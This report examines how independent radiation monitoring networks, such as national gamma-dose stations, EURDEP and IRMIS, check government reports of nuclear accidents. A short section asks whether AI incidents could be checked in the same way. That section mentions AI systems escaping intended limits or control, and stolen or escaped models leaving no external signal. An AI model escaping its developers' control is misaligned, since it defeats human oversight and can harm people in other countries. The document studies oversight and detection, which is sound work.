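# Independent radiation monitoring networks as a check on state accident reporting, and whether AI incidents could be checked in a similar way

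## State accident reports and how radiation reveals a release

Radiation monitoring networks continuously measure radioactivity in the air or the radiation dose near the ground. Most belong to governments, which built them to warn their own populations. Since the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, they have also served as a way to detect releases from other countries, whether or not the governments there have announced them. Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl release before the Soviet Union had made any public statement.

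A state report is what a government officially says, or fails to say, about an accident under its jurisdiction. A treaty governs these reports. When the government says nothing about an accident, or says something false, others may still learn of it through independent sensing, which is measurement whose collection and publication that government does not control. This sensing has developed alongside the treaty, in networks that mostly had other purposes.

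### What a state must report, and what it decides for itself

Before Chernobyl, states had accepted very few binding rules on nuclear safety. Three lawyers at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and oversees civil nuclear energy, attribute this to power plants staying inside one state's jurisdiction, whereas ships and aircraft cross borders (*International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period*, OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006). The IAEA issued guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, but they were only recommendations. After Chernobyl, governments took four months to negotiate a binding treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force in October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the convention lists 136 parties, including four international organisations but not North Korea.

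Article 1 of the 1986 convention, in the Centre for International Law's text, covers accidents involving reactors "wherever located", fuel-cycle and waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, farming, research and spacecraft. The duty to report applies only if the accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release crosses a border, or may cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

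When both conditions hold, Article 2 requires the state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the states that the release may physically affect. The notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly provide the information listed in Article 5, which covers the facility, the assumed or established cause, the quantity, composition and effective height of the release, the weather, the results of environmental monitoring, the protective measures taken outside the site, and how the state expects the release to develop. If this information were complete and honest, a neighbour could work out much of how the release would affect it. But the state has to provide only the data "then available" to it, and it can restrict how recipients use the information by marking it confidential.

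The reporting state also makes the most important judgement, which is whether a release is significant for a neighbour. No article sets a dose or a quantity of radioactivity above which it is. The government with the accident on its territory decides first, using data that it alone may hold at the time. It then works out which states the release might affect and so which ones it has to tell.

The lawyer Berthold Moser reads the duty broadly. In a 1989 commentary that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted, he takes it to apply when a release is probable and might cross a border. On that reading, a government that waits for proof of harm abroad is already in breach. This is probably the better reading of the words, but it does little for a neighbouring country that does not know anything has happened.

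The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" notify others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. Moser attributes the exclusion of weapons to nuclear-armed states' refusal to put them under international rules. India complained about this omission when it signed. In Moser's view, however, the duty does not depend on whether a facility, such as a reactor, is civil or military. The IAEA's lawyers add that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accepted a duty to report all accidents, which implicitly includes those at their military facilities.

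A state that doubts a report has few remedies under the convention. An affected party may ask for more information, and the reporting state should answer promptly, as far as is "reasonably practicable". A dispute goes to negotiation and, after a year, to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of the states opted out of that step when it joined. Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The convention does not provide for inspectors or for checking a state's report against outside evidence. Under Article 4, the IAEA must pass on the information it receives. Cameron (1988), writing in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, called the convention and its companion treaty on emergency assistance a considerable achievement, but said they underlined how determined states were to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

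Article 8 does point towards independent monitoring. It lets a country with no nuclear activities of its own ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system, if it borders a country that has a nuclear programme and has not joined the convention. The drafters evidently accepted that a country needs instruments when its neighbour has no duty to report. The same reasoning applies when the neighbour has joined but does not report an accident, though Article 8 does not cover that case.

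### What escapes, and how far it goes

A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms of uranium and plutonium, and most of the fragments are radioactive. A radioactive form of an element is called a radionuclide and is identified by its mass number, the count of protons and neutrons in its nucleus, as in caesium-137 or iodine-131. While the fuel stays cool and its metal casing intact, nearly all of this material stays inside. If the fuel overheats, the elements escape roughly in order of how easily they vaporise. Xenon and krypton escape first because they are already gases and react with almost nothing. Iodine, caesium and tellurium follow at temperatures that a failing core can reach. Strontium and plutonium mostly stay behind unless an explosion or fire throws out pieces of the fuel. That happened at Chernobyl, where, according to Moser, burning gases carried fuel material about 1,500 metres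 up.

A reprocessing plant holds an older mixture of radionuclides than a reactor does. Its operators dissolve used fuel in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium, usually after the fuel has cooled for years and the short-lived radionuclides have decayed. Krypton-85 escapes when the fuel dissolves, even in normal operation. An accident could also release caesium-137 or ruthenium-106, which forms a volatile compound under strongly oxidising conditions. The mixture in the air therefore helps identify the kind of plant it came from. Iodine-131 points to a reactor that was running until recently or to a medical isotope producer, while ruthenium-106 without iodine points to another source, such as a reprocessing plant.

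Once outside, the hot vapours condense onto dust particles, many of them smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Particles this small settle so slowly that the wind can carry them thousands of kilometres. Rain brings them down much sooner and leaves patches of contamination where it falls. Rain does not wash out xenon and krypton, so they travel on and thin out as they mix with clean air. The air that carries these particles and gases downwind is called the plume. Winds at different heights blow in different directions, which is why Article 5 of the convention includes the height of the release.

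### Becquerels, half-lives and doses

The becquerel (Bq) is the unit of activity, equal to one radioactive decay per second. Laboratories report activity in air per cubic metre, and the values from distant accidents are very small. At a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre, one decay occurs in each cubic metre of air about every twelve days.

The half-life of a radionuclide is the time in which half of its atoms decay. If a sample starts with activity A₀, its activity after time t is

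A(t) = A₀ × (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is the half-life. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so after eighty days about a thousandth of it remains. Caesium-137 has a half-life of thirty years and is still in European soils from 1986. Caesium-134, at two years, lies between the two. Because each radionuclide fades at its own fixed rate, the ratio between two of them changes in a predictable way, and an analyst who knows roughly what the ratio was at the start can estimate the age of the material.

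The harm from a given level of activity depends on the type of radiation, its energy, and whether the source is outside or inside the body. The sievert is the unit of dose that takes biological effect into account, and monitoring stations give the gamma dose rate in nanosieverts (billionths of a sievert) per hour, or nSv/h. Rocks, cosmic rays and natural radon gas produce a background of typically around 100 nSv/h, which varies with location and weather.

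Gamma rays also make it possible to identify radionuclides. After many kinds of decay, the new nucleus releases surplus energy as a gamma ray, and the structure of that nucleus determines the amount. The decay of caesium-137 produces gamma rays of 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and the main gamma ray from iodine-131 is at 364 keV. A germanium detector can distinguish gamma rays only a few keV apart, so a sample that contains a dozen radionuclides gives a spectrum of narrow peaks, which the analyst matches against published tables. The height of each peak gives the quantity. The method does not work for some radionuclides, such as strontium-90, which emits no useful gamma ray. Laboratories have to separate it chemically before they can measure it.

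### Two kinds of instrument

A dose-rate station counts gamma rays as they arrive and measures their combined effect, giving a reading within minutes without a laboratory. Sangiorgi, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues (2020), in *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP)*, describe the ideal site as flat, undisturbed grassland with the probe one metre above the ground. The same probe on a town roof can give considerably different readings.

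Readings from an ordinary station do not show what caused a rise. Rain can raise them by washing natural radon products out of the air, and so can faulty electronics. Sangiorgi and colleagues warn that an isolated high value does not show that radioactivity has increased, and that even high values at several neighbouring stations may not show it. A small artificial rise cannot be distinguished from natural variation.

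A high-volume air sampler pumps air through a filter for days to collect particles, and a laboratory then measures the filter with a gamma detector. Suppose a sampler draws 500 cubic metres an hour for a week, through air containing one millionth of a becquerel of caesium-137 per cubic metre, a concentration too low for any dose-rate station to detect. The filter would collect about 0.08 Bq from 84,000 cubic metres of air, which would produce some 7,000 decays in a day of counting. A detector that registered 3% of them would record roughly 200, enough for a clear peak if the background is low.

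Sampling air with filters is slow. At most European sampling stations, staff change the filters by hand once or twice a week and take them to a laboratory, and the results can reach the shared European database more than a week later, according to Sangiorgi and colleagues. Newer automatic stations are faster. Filters also let xenon and krypton through, so measuring those gases requires separate equipment. Some countries have begun to install spectrometric probes, which identify radionuclides on the spot but are far less sensitive than samplers and are most useful close to an accident.

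In autumn 2017, air samplers in many European countries picked up ruthenium-106, with daily averages above 0.1 Bq per cubic metre in places, but the extra gamma dose rate was too small for the dose-rate network to detect. Sangiorgi and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole passage of the plume gave an external dose of 0.09 nanosieverts in Budapest, which natural background delivers in about three seconds. Samplers can detect a release across a continent at levels with no significance for health, and a government could argue that the treaty never required it to report such a release.

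### Four kinds of independence

A measurement is independent only in relation to a particular party. A German government station can independently check Russia's reports of an accident in Russia, but not Germany's reports of an accident in Germany. National borders are only a rough guide to independence, because several parties can be involved in producing one reading.

A sensor's owner decides whether to install it and where, such as around the owner's reactors or along its borders. The operator controls the running instrument and can switch it off, let it fall into disrepair, or leave a filter unmeasured. The owner and the operator may also be separate from the country where the instrument stands. For example, European Commission staff run a small network at Ispra, in Italy, on a site that Sangiorgi and colleagues describe as Commission territory.

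A reading that passes through a national server before anyone abroad receives it can arrive late, altered, or not at all. On EURDEP, the platform through which European countries share their readings, national providers can overwrite figures they have already sent. This lets them send figures immediately and correct faulty ones later. But a provider could also use it to remove a true reading, and an outsider could detect the change only with a copy of the original.

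The right to publish is the last of the four. A foreign government or an international body may have a reading that shows a release but be unable or unwilling to publish it. Sangiorgi and colleagues note that data on EURDEP remain under their suppliers' copyright and that only authorised users have full access, while the public map shows averages and maximum values for the last 24 hours. A ministry in a neighbouring country may therefore know much more about a release than its citizens do.

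Control over the sensors matters more than control over publication. If the reporting state owns and operates every sensor near an accident, publishing the data freely adds little, because the state can interfere with the sensors before there is any data to publish. Sensors beyond its borders avoid that problem, but they are farther away, and the radioactive material is diluted by the time it reaches them.

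### AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or escapes intended limits in a way that could cause it. Published definitions differ on whether to include events that have not caused harm. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has followed and files the rest under "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the European Union's narrower legal category of "serious incident", which centres on deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. For loss of control, the most extreme case, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition that requires systems to be outside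 anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. A much smaller escape can still matter to other countries.

Records of an AI incident usually sit with the developer, or with a government that runs the system or receives the developer's report under one of the new reporting laws. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a set of reporting criteria and found that the criteria depended on who is in a position to detect what. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model's weights, the files that make up the trained system, but not see the harm that follows elsewhere, while the victim may not know that an AI system was involved. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the nuclear Early Notification Convention, whose duty to notify would be fairly easy to copy into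 a new treaty. But a neighbouring country can detect an unreported nuclear release from its radiation, such as the 662 keV line of caesium-137, and a stolen or escaped model gives off no comparable signal. Any outside check has to start from whatever traces the model leaves on machines that other people control.

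## National gamma-dose networks after Chernobyl

Governments began measuring fallout, the radioactive material that settles out of the air, in the 1950s, when nuclear weapons tests were spreading it around the world. Swedish defence researchers collected it from air and rain in 1957 and 1958. According to Forsvarets Forskningsanstalt's *The Radioactive Fallout in Sweden 1957-1958*, they waited a month after each sampling period before measuring the beta activity at ten stations. That was soon enough to follow a slow build-up but too late to give warning. Around 1960 Sweden also set up 25 gamma stations, which recorded continuously and were still running in 1986.

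West Germany built its stations to measure radiation in a nuclear war. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), which has run the network since 1997, gives its history in *What's the purpose of an ODL measuring system?* (ODL is the German abbreviation for local dose rate). At first, someone at each station read a Geiger counter and reported the result to a regional warning office. Automatic stations followed in the 1970s, and there were about 1,200 by 1984. An operator telephoned them one at a time, at two minutes a call, and collecting all the readings took seven or eight hours. The probes could detect the radiation after a bomb but not the natural background. When the Chernobyl plume arrived, only ten stations had newer probes sensitive enough to detect it.

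Sweden's gamma stations recorded the plume on the evening of 27 April 1986, but nobody acted on the readings until the next morning. The stations had no reliable way of alerting the radiation protection institute, which caused a delay of more than 12 hours, according to Snihs (1996) in *Contamination and Radiation Exposure*. In Finland, nobody was looking at the readings because of a civil servants' strike. At about 10 a.m. on 28 April, the Swedish institute learned that gate monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power plant had sounded for employees who had crossed open ground. Plant staff suspected their own reactors at first, but defence researchers had ruled that out by 1 p.m. The mixture of radionuclides on a Stockholm air filter pointed to a reactor accident, and wind data traced the air back to the western Soviet Union. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl*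 (1986) lists five candidate sites from that analysis, including Chernobyl. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after the Swedish government had contacted it.

The episode exposed two weaknesses in Sweden's network that a denser, automatic one could fix. The network had no alarm, and its 25 stations were too few for fallout that depended on where it rained. The dose rate rose tenfold at the station in Umeå and not at all at some others, while measurements near Gävle, away from the fixed stations, found a hundredfold rise. By 1996 Sweden had 37 stations with automatic alarms, according to *Tio år efter kärnkraftolyckan i Tjernobyl* (1996), a review by the Swedish institute SSI. A 1987 law gave Germany's wartime network the job of monitoring the environment, and many countries without an automatic network built one.

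### From gamma ray to alarm

Most stations count gamma rays with a Geiger-Müller tube, a sealed cylinder of gas with a wire along its axis and several hundred volts between the wire and the wall. A gamma ray that strikes the wall can knock an electron into the gas. The voltage accelerates this electron until it frees others from the gas atoms, and these free more in turn until the whole tube discharges and produces one electrical pulse. The pulses are all the same size, whatever the energy of the gamma ray, so the tube can count gamma rays but cannot identify the radionuclide that emitted them.

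Some stations use a proportional counter instead. It works at a lower voltage, which keeps the size of each pulse proportional to the energy deposited in the gas. This helps filter out noise. But a gamma ray usually leaves only part of its energy in the gas, so a proportional counter is also poor at identifying radionuclides.

The electronics then convert the count into a dose rate, using a factor that technicians find by exposing the probe to a source of known strength. If the factor is one pulse a minute for each nSv/h, a probe in a background of 100 nSv/h counts about 1,000 pulses in ten minutes. Because radioactive decay is random, such a count typically varies by about its square root, here 32 pulses, or roughly 3 nSv/h. A real rise of 3 nSv/h would therefore be hard to tell from chance in a single reading, but a rise of 20 nSv/h would stand out. BfS puts the sensitivity of its current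 probes at roughly 20 nSv/h in ten-minute data. Averaging over several hours reduces the random variation, but natural changes in the background then become the main obstacle to detecting a small rise.

Germany has about 1,700 stations, according to BfS's *Monitoring of the ambient gamma dose rate*. They take a reading every ten minutes and normally send their data every hour, most over the mobile phone network. If a reading exceeds the station's threshold, the probe transmits it at once. An on-call team then looks for a natural cause, at any hour, according to BfS's *The ODL measuring network*. The probes also compare the pulse rates of their two counting channels every ten minutes, which helps reveal a fault in either one.

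Choosing an alarm threshold means balancing false alarms against missed releases. BfS takes account of the ground at each station, random variation in the detector and lasting changes such as snow cover. Switzerland's main network has a single threshold of 1,000 nSv/h, according to *Monitoring local dose rate* by the country's National Emergency Operations Centre (NEOC). That is about ten times a typical background. Few if any of Sweden's stations would have reached it in April 1986, since the largest rise among them was tenfold. NEOC's staff also evaluate the data every day, so they could notice a smaller rise even though it would not set off the automatic alarm.

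### Background and false peaks

A probe measures everything that reaches it at once:

measured dose rate = ground + cosmic rays + instrument + any release

The ground emits gamma rays from potassium-40 and from uranium, thorium and their decay products. Granite contains more of these than most rocks, which is why readings in the Black Forest are higher than on the northern German plain. Cosmic rays add more at high altitude, where there is less air to absorb them. Together these sources give 50 to 180 nSv/h in Germany. The instrument adds pulses of its own, for example from traces of radioactivity in its materials.

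An analyst has to subtract the other three terms to find a release's contribution. *Characterization of dose rate instruments for environmental radiation monitoring* (Wissmann, Rupp and Stöhlker) describes how BfS and Germany's national measurement institute determined these terms for the probes in the German network. They measured each type of instrument's internal background and its response to cosmic rays and to gamma rays like those from the ground, and compared the results with those from a reference high-pressure ionisation chamber. *The German Dose Rate Monitoring Network and Implemented Data Harmonization Techniques* (Stöhlker, Bleher and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of correction across the network, which then had roughly 1,800 stations. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sites.

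The background also changes from hour to hour. Snow lowers a reading because it shields the probe from the ground. Rain raises it and is the most common cause of false peaks. Radon-222, a gas in the decay chain of uranium-238, seeps out of the soil and decays in the air into solid radionuclides, including lead-214 and bismuth-214, which stick to dust. Rain washes the dust down and concentrates it on the ground around the probe, which can briefly double the reading. Lead-214 and bismuth-214 have half-lives of 27 and 20 minutes, so the peak fades within a few hours once the rain stops, whereas caesium-137 on the ground would keep the reading high for years.

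Analysts can assess a peak before it fades by comparing neighbouring stations and checking the weather. A rise at only one station suggests a fault or a local cause, while a release should raise readings at successive stations downwind. The BfS website shows readings alongside rain radar, so the public can also see whether a peak coincided with a shower. A peak during rain is not necessarily harmless, because rain also brings down radioactive material from an accident. Rain caused Sweden's heaviest deposits in 1986.

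A spectrometric probe can resolve such cases by measuring the energy of each gamma ray. On 28 April 1986, Swedish geologists took a spectrometer onto a roof in Uppsala and found that the extra radiation was not natural, according to the Geological Survey of Sweden's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. Since 2018 BfS has had spectrometric probes at about 20 stations near nuclear sites. Their lanthanum bromide crystals give off flashes of light whose brightness is proportional to the energy absorbed, and the probes produce a spectrum every ten minutes. Bismuth-214 and iodine-131 give different peaks, so an analyst can recognise a release even when it has raised the total dose rate only slightly. At the other stations, nearly 99% of the network, analysts still have to rely on readings from neighbouring stations and weather data.

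The UK has far fewer monitors to compare. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ambient gamma radiation dose rates across the UK* (2024) covers 96 fixed and mobile monitors that report hourly. That is about one for every 2,500 square kilometres, compared with one for every 210 in Germany. A rain shower or a small plume could easily pass over a single monitor and miss the rest. The department investigates unusually high readings and says that weather or power problems may be responsible, but that the cause is often unknown. It leaves the unexplained values in the published data, which is more honest than deleting them but means that a few odd readings in the UK record would not prove a release.

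### Where governments put their stations

According to Sangiorgi and colleagues, European countries place stations on a regular grid, along their borders, around nuclear plants or near large populations, and many combine these approaches. A grid suits fallout from far away, because rain washes it to the ground and nobody can know in advance where it will rain. Germany's basic grid has a station about every 20 km, and covering the whole country at that spacing would take about 900 stations. Many of the German stations outside this grid are within 100 km of nuclear sites.

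Stations around a plant can detect a release that would be too dilute to register farther away. In Switzerland, the nuclear regulator runs 57 such stations near the power plants and the main nuclear research institute, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Radioactivity alarm system*. These stations are a check on the plant's operator, but a much weaker check on the government that controls them. Some governments have withheld or disputed readings.

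Border stations are common in countries that have no nuclear plants and mainly worry about their neighbours'. They give the earliest reading of a plume from abroad, but they cannot show where it comes down after passing them. Germany has a spectrometric probe on its side of the Rhine, opposite the Swiss nuclear power plant at Leibstadt. If that plant had an accident and the wind blew north, Germany could identify the radionuclides from its own nearby measurements, without relying on Switzerland. Few other places allow this, since most reactors are much farther from a foreign border.

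City stations are mainly used to decide how to protect people. In *Measurement creates trust* (2024), BfS announced plans for about 100 new stations in 15 large German cities, in places such as shopping streets and railway stations. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the network's original purpose relevant again, and BfS is making the network more resistant to power cuts and cyberattacks.

The UK set up its network, RIMNET, after Chernobyl to deal with accidents overseas, but did not rely on it to detect them. DECC, then the energy department, expected to hear of a foreign accident through the official notification arrangements, according to its *RIMNET FAQs* (since withdrawn). It would then use the monitors to measure the effects on Britain. A sparse network is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves the country more dependent on the foreign government's report.

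### How large a release has to be

A calculation shows how far the ruthenium-106 of autumn 2017 was below what these stations can detect. The highest concentration that any European laboratory measured was 176 thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre. For a person standing in a large, evenly contaminated body of air,

dose rate = concentration × submersion coefficient × 3,600 seconds

where the submersion coefficient is the dose per second for each becquerel per cubic metre. EPA (1993), the US Environmental Protection Agency, tabulates these coefficients in its Federal Guidance Report 12. The value for ruthenium-106 itself is zero, because it emits no gamma rays. But it decays into rhodium-106, which does emit them and has a half-life of only 30 seconds, so the two are present in equal activity. The coefficient for rhodium-106 is 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁴ Sv per Bq·s·m⁻³, which gives

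0.176 × 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 3,600 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹² Sv/h, or 0.0066 nSv/h.

This is about 3,000 times smaller than the 20 nSv/h rise that a German station can detect in ten minutes. Even if averaging lowered the detectable rise to a few nSv/h, it would still be several hundred times too small. The air would have to contain about 530 Bq/m³ of ruthenium-106, or about 300 Bq/m³ of iodine-131, to add 20 nSv/h.

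Those are very high concentrations. In Stockholm in 1986, iodine-131 probably peaked at around 50 Bq per cubic metre, which by the same formula adds only about 3 nSv/h. Some Swedish stations still recorded large rises, partly because the plume contained many other radionuclides and partly because the formula leaves out material on the ground. Rain can collect radionuclides from a deep layer of air and deposit them within a few metres of the probe, where they keep emitting gamma rays after the plume has gone. A dose-rate network is therefore most likely to detect a distant accident if it rains while the plume is overhead.

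Gamma-dose networks can be expected to detect a serious accident in their own country or just across the border, and one as large as Chernobyl from more than a thousand kilometres away, at least where the plume meets rain. They can miss even a very severe accident if it is far enough away. The German network registered no rise from the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, and BfS found traces only with special equipment at its Schauinsland station in the Black Forest. In 2024 BfS president Inge Paulini said that knowing "even a small increase in radioactivity would not go undetected" had reassured people during the war in Ukraine. That may be true of Germany's measurements as a whole, but the dose-rate stations alone can miss a small increase.

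This limits what a government can conclude when its stations detect no increase. On 5 December 2026, Germany's environment ministry said there was still no sign of increased radioactivity after an incident at a Russian nuclear research centre, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Atomzwischenfall* (2026). Normal readings across the dose-rate network are good evidence that no heavy fallout has reached Germany, but weak evidence about what happened in Russia. The readings would be the same after a release as small as the one in 2017, or after a much larger one that the wind carried east.

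## EURDEP: how European countries have pooled their readings since the 1990s

A national network measures only the radiation that reaches its own territory, so a government needs readings from other countries within hours to know whether a plume is on its way. By 1986 several European countries had automatic networks, and some had agreed in pairs to share their readings, according to Sangiorgi and colleagues. These agreements were too narrow for Chernobyl, which contaminated most of the continent. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, then passed a law on sharing information in an emergency, and the Commission later launched the European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP) to carry the measurements.

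### What Decision 87/600 requires

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987* (1987), better known as Decision 87/600/Euratom, is still in force. It requires a member state to share information when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its public in a radiological emergency, such as evacuating a town. The cause may be an accident, or abnormal radioactivity that the state has detected at home or abroad and that is likely to harm its people. The state must notify the Commission and the members likely to be affected "forthwith", and give its reasons for acting.

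The Early Notification Convention applies instead when a release could matter to another country. A government can argue for days about whether that is so, but it knows whether it has evacuated people. The Soviet government evacuated Pripyat on 27 April 1986, more than a day before it announced the accident. Under a rule like the Community's, it would have had to tell its neighbours at once. However, under the decision, a government that hides an accident by leaving people where they are does not have to notify the other members. The decision also does not cover releases too small to prompt protective measures, such as the ruthenium-106 release of 2017.

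Once the duty applies, the state must send much the same information as under the convention, including the results of environmental monitoring. The decision adds measurements of food, animal feed and drinking water. But the state must send this information only "as far as practicable and appropriate" and only if doing so does not endanger national security, and it can supply it in confidence.

Article 4 is more useful for checking a state report, because one country's notification leads to readings from many countries. Every member that receives the information must send the Commission the radioactivity levels its own monitoring facilities are measuring, and the Commission forwards them to all the other members. The Commission must also pass on whatever it learns about nuclear accidents outside the Community, especially in adjacent countries.

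The decision does not mention EURDEP or any continuous exchange of readings in normal times. Articles 35 and 36 of the Euratom Treaty create the routine duty, requiring members to monitor radioactivity continuously and report the levels to the Commission. Sangiorgi and colleagues describe participation in EURDEP as mandatory for EU members. They also write that the decision requires governments to make monitoring data available to the public, but the text only requires a government to tell the other members how it is informing its public.

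Countries outside the EU take part by choice, in most cases under a memorandum of understanding. They have a good reason to join, because a participant that submits its own readings gets unlimited access to everyone else's (De Cort, 2018, *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform*). A non-EU country that stopped sending data might lose that access, but it would not be breaking EU law.

### From six countries to about forty

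Sangiorgi and colleagues write that EURDEP was launched in 1994, but also that the exchange began in 1985, when six countries e-mailed readings from about 300 stations once a week, in various national formats. The 1985 date is probably a misprint for 1995, because it falls before both Chernobyl and the decision that led to EURDEP, and the paper's subtitle refers to 25 years of data exchange up to 2020. De Cort's list of participants, which starts in 1996 with 12 countries, also fits the later date.

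By 1998, 20 countries had joined. Russia followed in 2003 and Belarus in 2015. Ukraine, where Chernobyl is located, did not join until 2016, so EURDEP had no readings from it for more than two decades.

About 40 is the safest figure for later participation, as totals depend on what is counted. De Cort lists 44 participants by early 2018, including Canada and Hong Kong, but says the gamma readings came from 39 European countries. Sangiorgi and colleagues count 40 networks in 2019: those of 38 European countries, Canada's, and a small one at Ispra in Italy that belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which manages EURDEP. In August 2026 the Centre's public map showed measurements from about 5,500 stations but did not give the number of countries.

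### How a reading reaches other countries

Suppose a probe in eastern Lithuania records 95 nSv/h at noon. Lithuania's national server converts the reading to a common format, which includes the station and its position, the start and end of the measurement, and the value. According to the European Commission's *EUropean Radiological Data Exchange Platform* (2019), the current version of the format dates from 2002. Emergency-planning systems such as RODOS and ARGOS also use this format, so a forecaster can load the readings without converting them.

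Three central nodes then collect the file, at the Joint Research Centre in Ispra, the German radiation protection office BfS in Freiburg, and the Commission's energy department in Luxembourg. Each node gathers the data from all the national servers and offers them to every participant, so the exchange continues if one node fails. De Cort counts four sites, which synchronise every five minutes. The Ispra node also checks the data and loads them into the database behind EURDEP's maps.

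Each country must make its readings available at least once a day in normal times and at least once every two hours in an emergency. Most send their data within two hours of the measurement all year round.

Each reading carries one of three labels: non-verified, verified or non-plausible. The Lithuanian reading would probably arrive as non-verified, because providers can send data first and check them later. After checking, providers in some countries relabel their readings as verified. Others leave everything as non-verified and only change or delete the values that fail their checks. An outsider therefore cannot assume that a non-verified reading is doubtful, or that a deleted one was removed to hide something.

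The reading then appears on two websites. The restricted site, which has an "expert map", is open to data providers, government bodies and international organisations that deal with emergencies, and a few researchers. Its users can download complete time series. The public site shows less, though more than it used to. In 2018 each country could delay the appearance of its readings there, and the public could not download them. The public site now includes an advanced map with hourly averages for up to 35 days, so a journalist or scientist who hears a rumour can look back for a rise.

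### Why EURDEP does not raise the alarm

EURDEP has no alerting function. A government that decides to announce an emergency does so through a separate system, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE), which has contact points on duty around the clock. A high value on EURDEP does not necessarily indicate an emergency, because it may come from a rain shower or a broken probe.

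The Joint Research Centre warns users not to act on EURDEP data without first consulting the data provider. This is sensible for most high readings. The provider knows whether a technician was calibrating the probe at the time, and a foreign ministry that issued a warning because of a radon peak would soon lose credibility. The rule works badly when the provider belongs to a government that is hiding an accident, because the user then has to ask that government about the reading.

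EURDEP's automatic notices have a similar limitation. De Cort lists a compulsory notice when gamma readings have been missing for 48 hours, repeated every six hours, and another when air-sample results have been missing for seven days. Notices of high values are optional. In 1986 the Chernobyl plume took about two days to reach Sweden's gamma stations. If a state stopped sending data straight after a similar accident, the plume could be over another country by the time the first notice went out.

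### If a participant stays silent

Belarus has one nuclear power plant, at Astravets, about 50 km from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. If the plant had a serious release that the Belarusian government did not announce, the closest stations would be Belarusian, and their readings would reach EURDEP only through a Belarusian provider. That provider could withhold the readings, label them non-plausible or replace them with normal values.

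If the wind were blowing towards Lithuania, this would achieve little. Lithuanian probes would record the plume soon after it crossed the border, Belarus could not alter their readings, and authorities across Europe would probably have them within hours. The rule about consulting the provider would do no harm, since the Lithuanian authorities would have good reason to answer. But a wind from the west would carry the plume across Belarus towards Russia. Both countries take part in EURDEP voluntarily and supply their own data, and stations in the EU might record nothing.

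Overwriting a reading is also riskier for a government than withholding it. Participants can download new files without limit as soon as they arrive, so a neighbour may well have a copy of the original. But providers routinely correct faulty values, so the neighbour would need other evidence, such as a rise at its own stations, to show that the first value was correct.

### Few air samples, and late ones

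Gamma readings from a foreign station rarely show what caused a rise in radiation. Measurements of individual radionuclides could, but EURDEP receives few of them. Fourteen countries sent some in February 2019, and Sangiorgi and colleagues name only nine that regularly sent concentrations in air: Switzerland, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Norway and Lithuania. France, which has more reactors than any other country in Europe, is not on the list. The participants have treated air samples as a high priority since 2015.

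Countries routinely send EURDEP readings mostly for radionuclides expected from a reactor accident, including iodine-131, tellurium-132 and two isotopes of caesium, along with some natural ones for comparison. Ruthenium-106 is not routinely reported, but EURDEP collected measurements of it in 2017, and the Joint Research Centre later published them as a dataset that anyone can download.

When staff change filters by hand, results can arrive more than a week late, by which time about half of any iodine-131 has decayed. A laboratory can correct for the decay, but it cannot determine which day the plume passed. If a plume passes in one day and the filter runs for seven, the result is a weekly average, one seventh of that day's concentration. For faint traces, European laboratories have relied more on the Ring of Five, their informal exchange of air measurements.

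### IRMIS, the worldwide counterpart

The IAEA runs a similar worldwide system, the International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS), which gets its European readings from EURDEP. In 2010 the IAEA and the Commission agreed to work towards a global exchange based on EURDEP, but the IAEA built IRMIS as a separate system instead. IRMIS collects data and shows them on a website. Unlike EURDEP, it does not pass complete files between participants.

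According to the IAEA, IRMIS had 48 participating countries and more than 6,000 stations in nationally operated networks after Iraq, Jordan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Thailand joined. Most of these stations must be European, since EURDEP alone has about 5,500. By the end of June 2025, the Philippines had begun to send data and the number of countries had risen to 54, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). That is less than a third of the agency's member states.

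When Georgia joined IRMIS, the IAEA explained that countries send routine readings voluntarily and, in an emergency, send further data when they consider it necessary. It also said that IRMIS is not an early warning system. The data are for authorities, who can access them at any hour, while the public mostly hears about them through the agency's statements. Governments run nearly all the sensors. Moldova is a small exception, with eight stations on loan from the IAEA. The loan gives the agency some say over the equipment, but the stations are on Moldovan territory.

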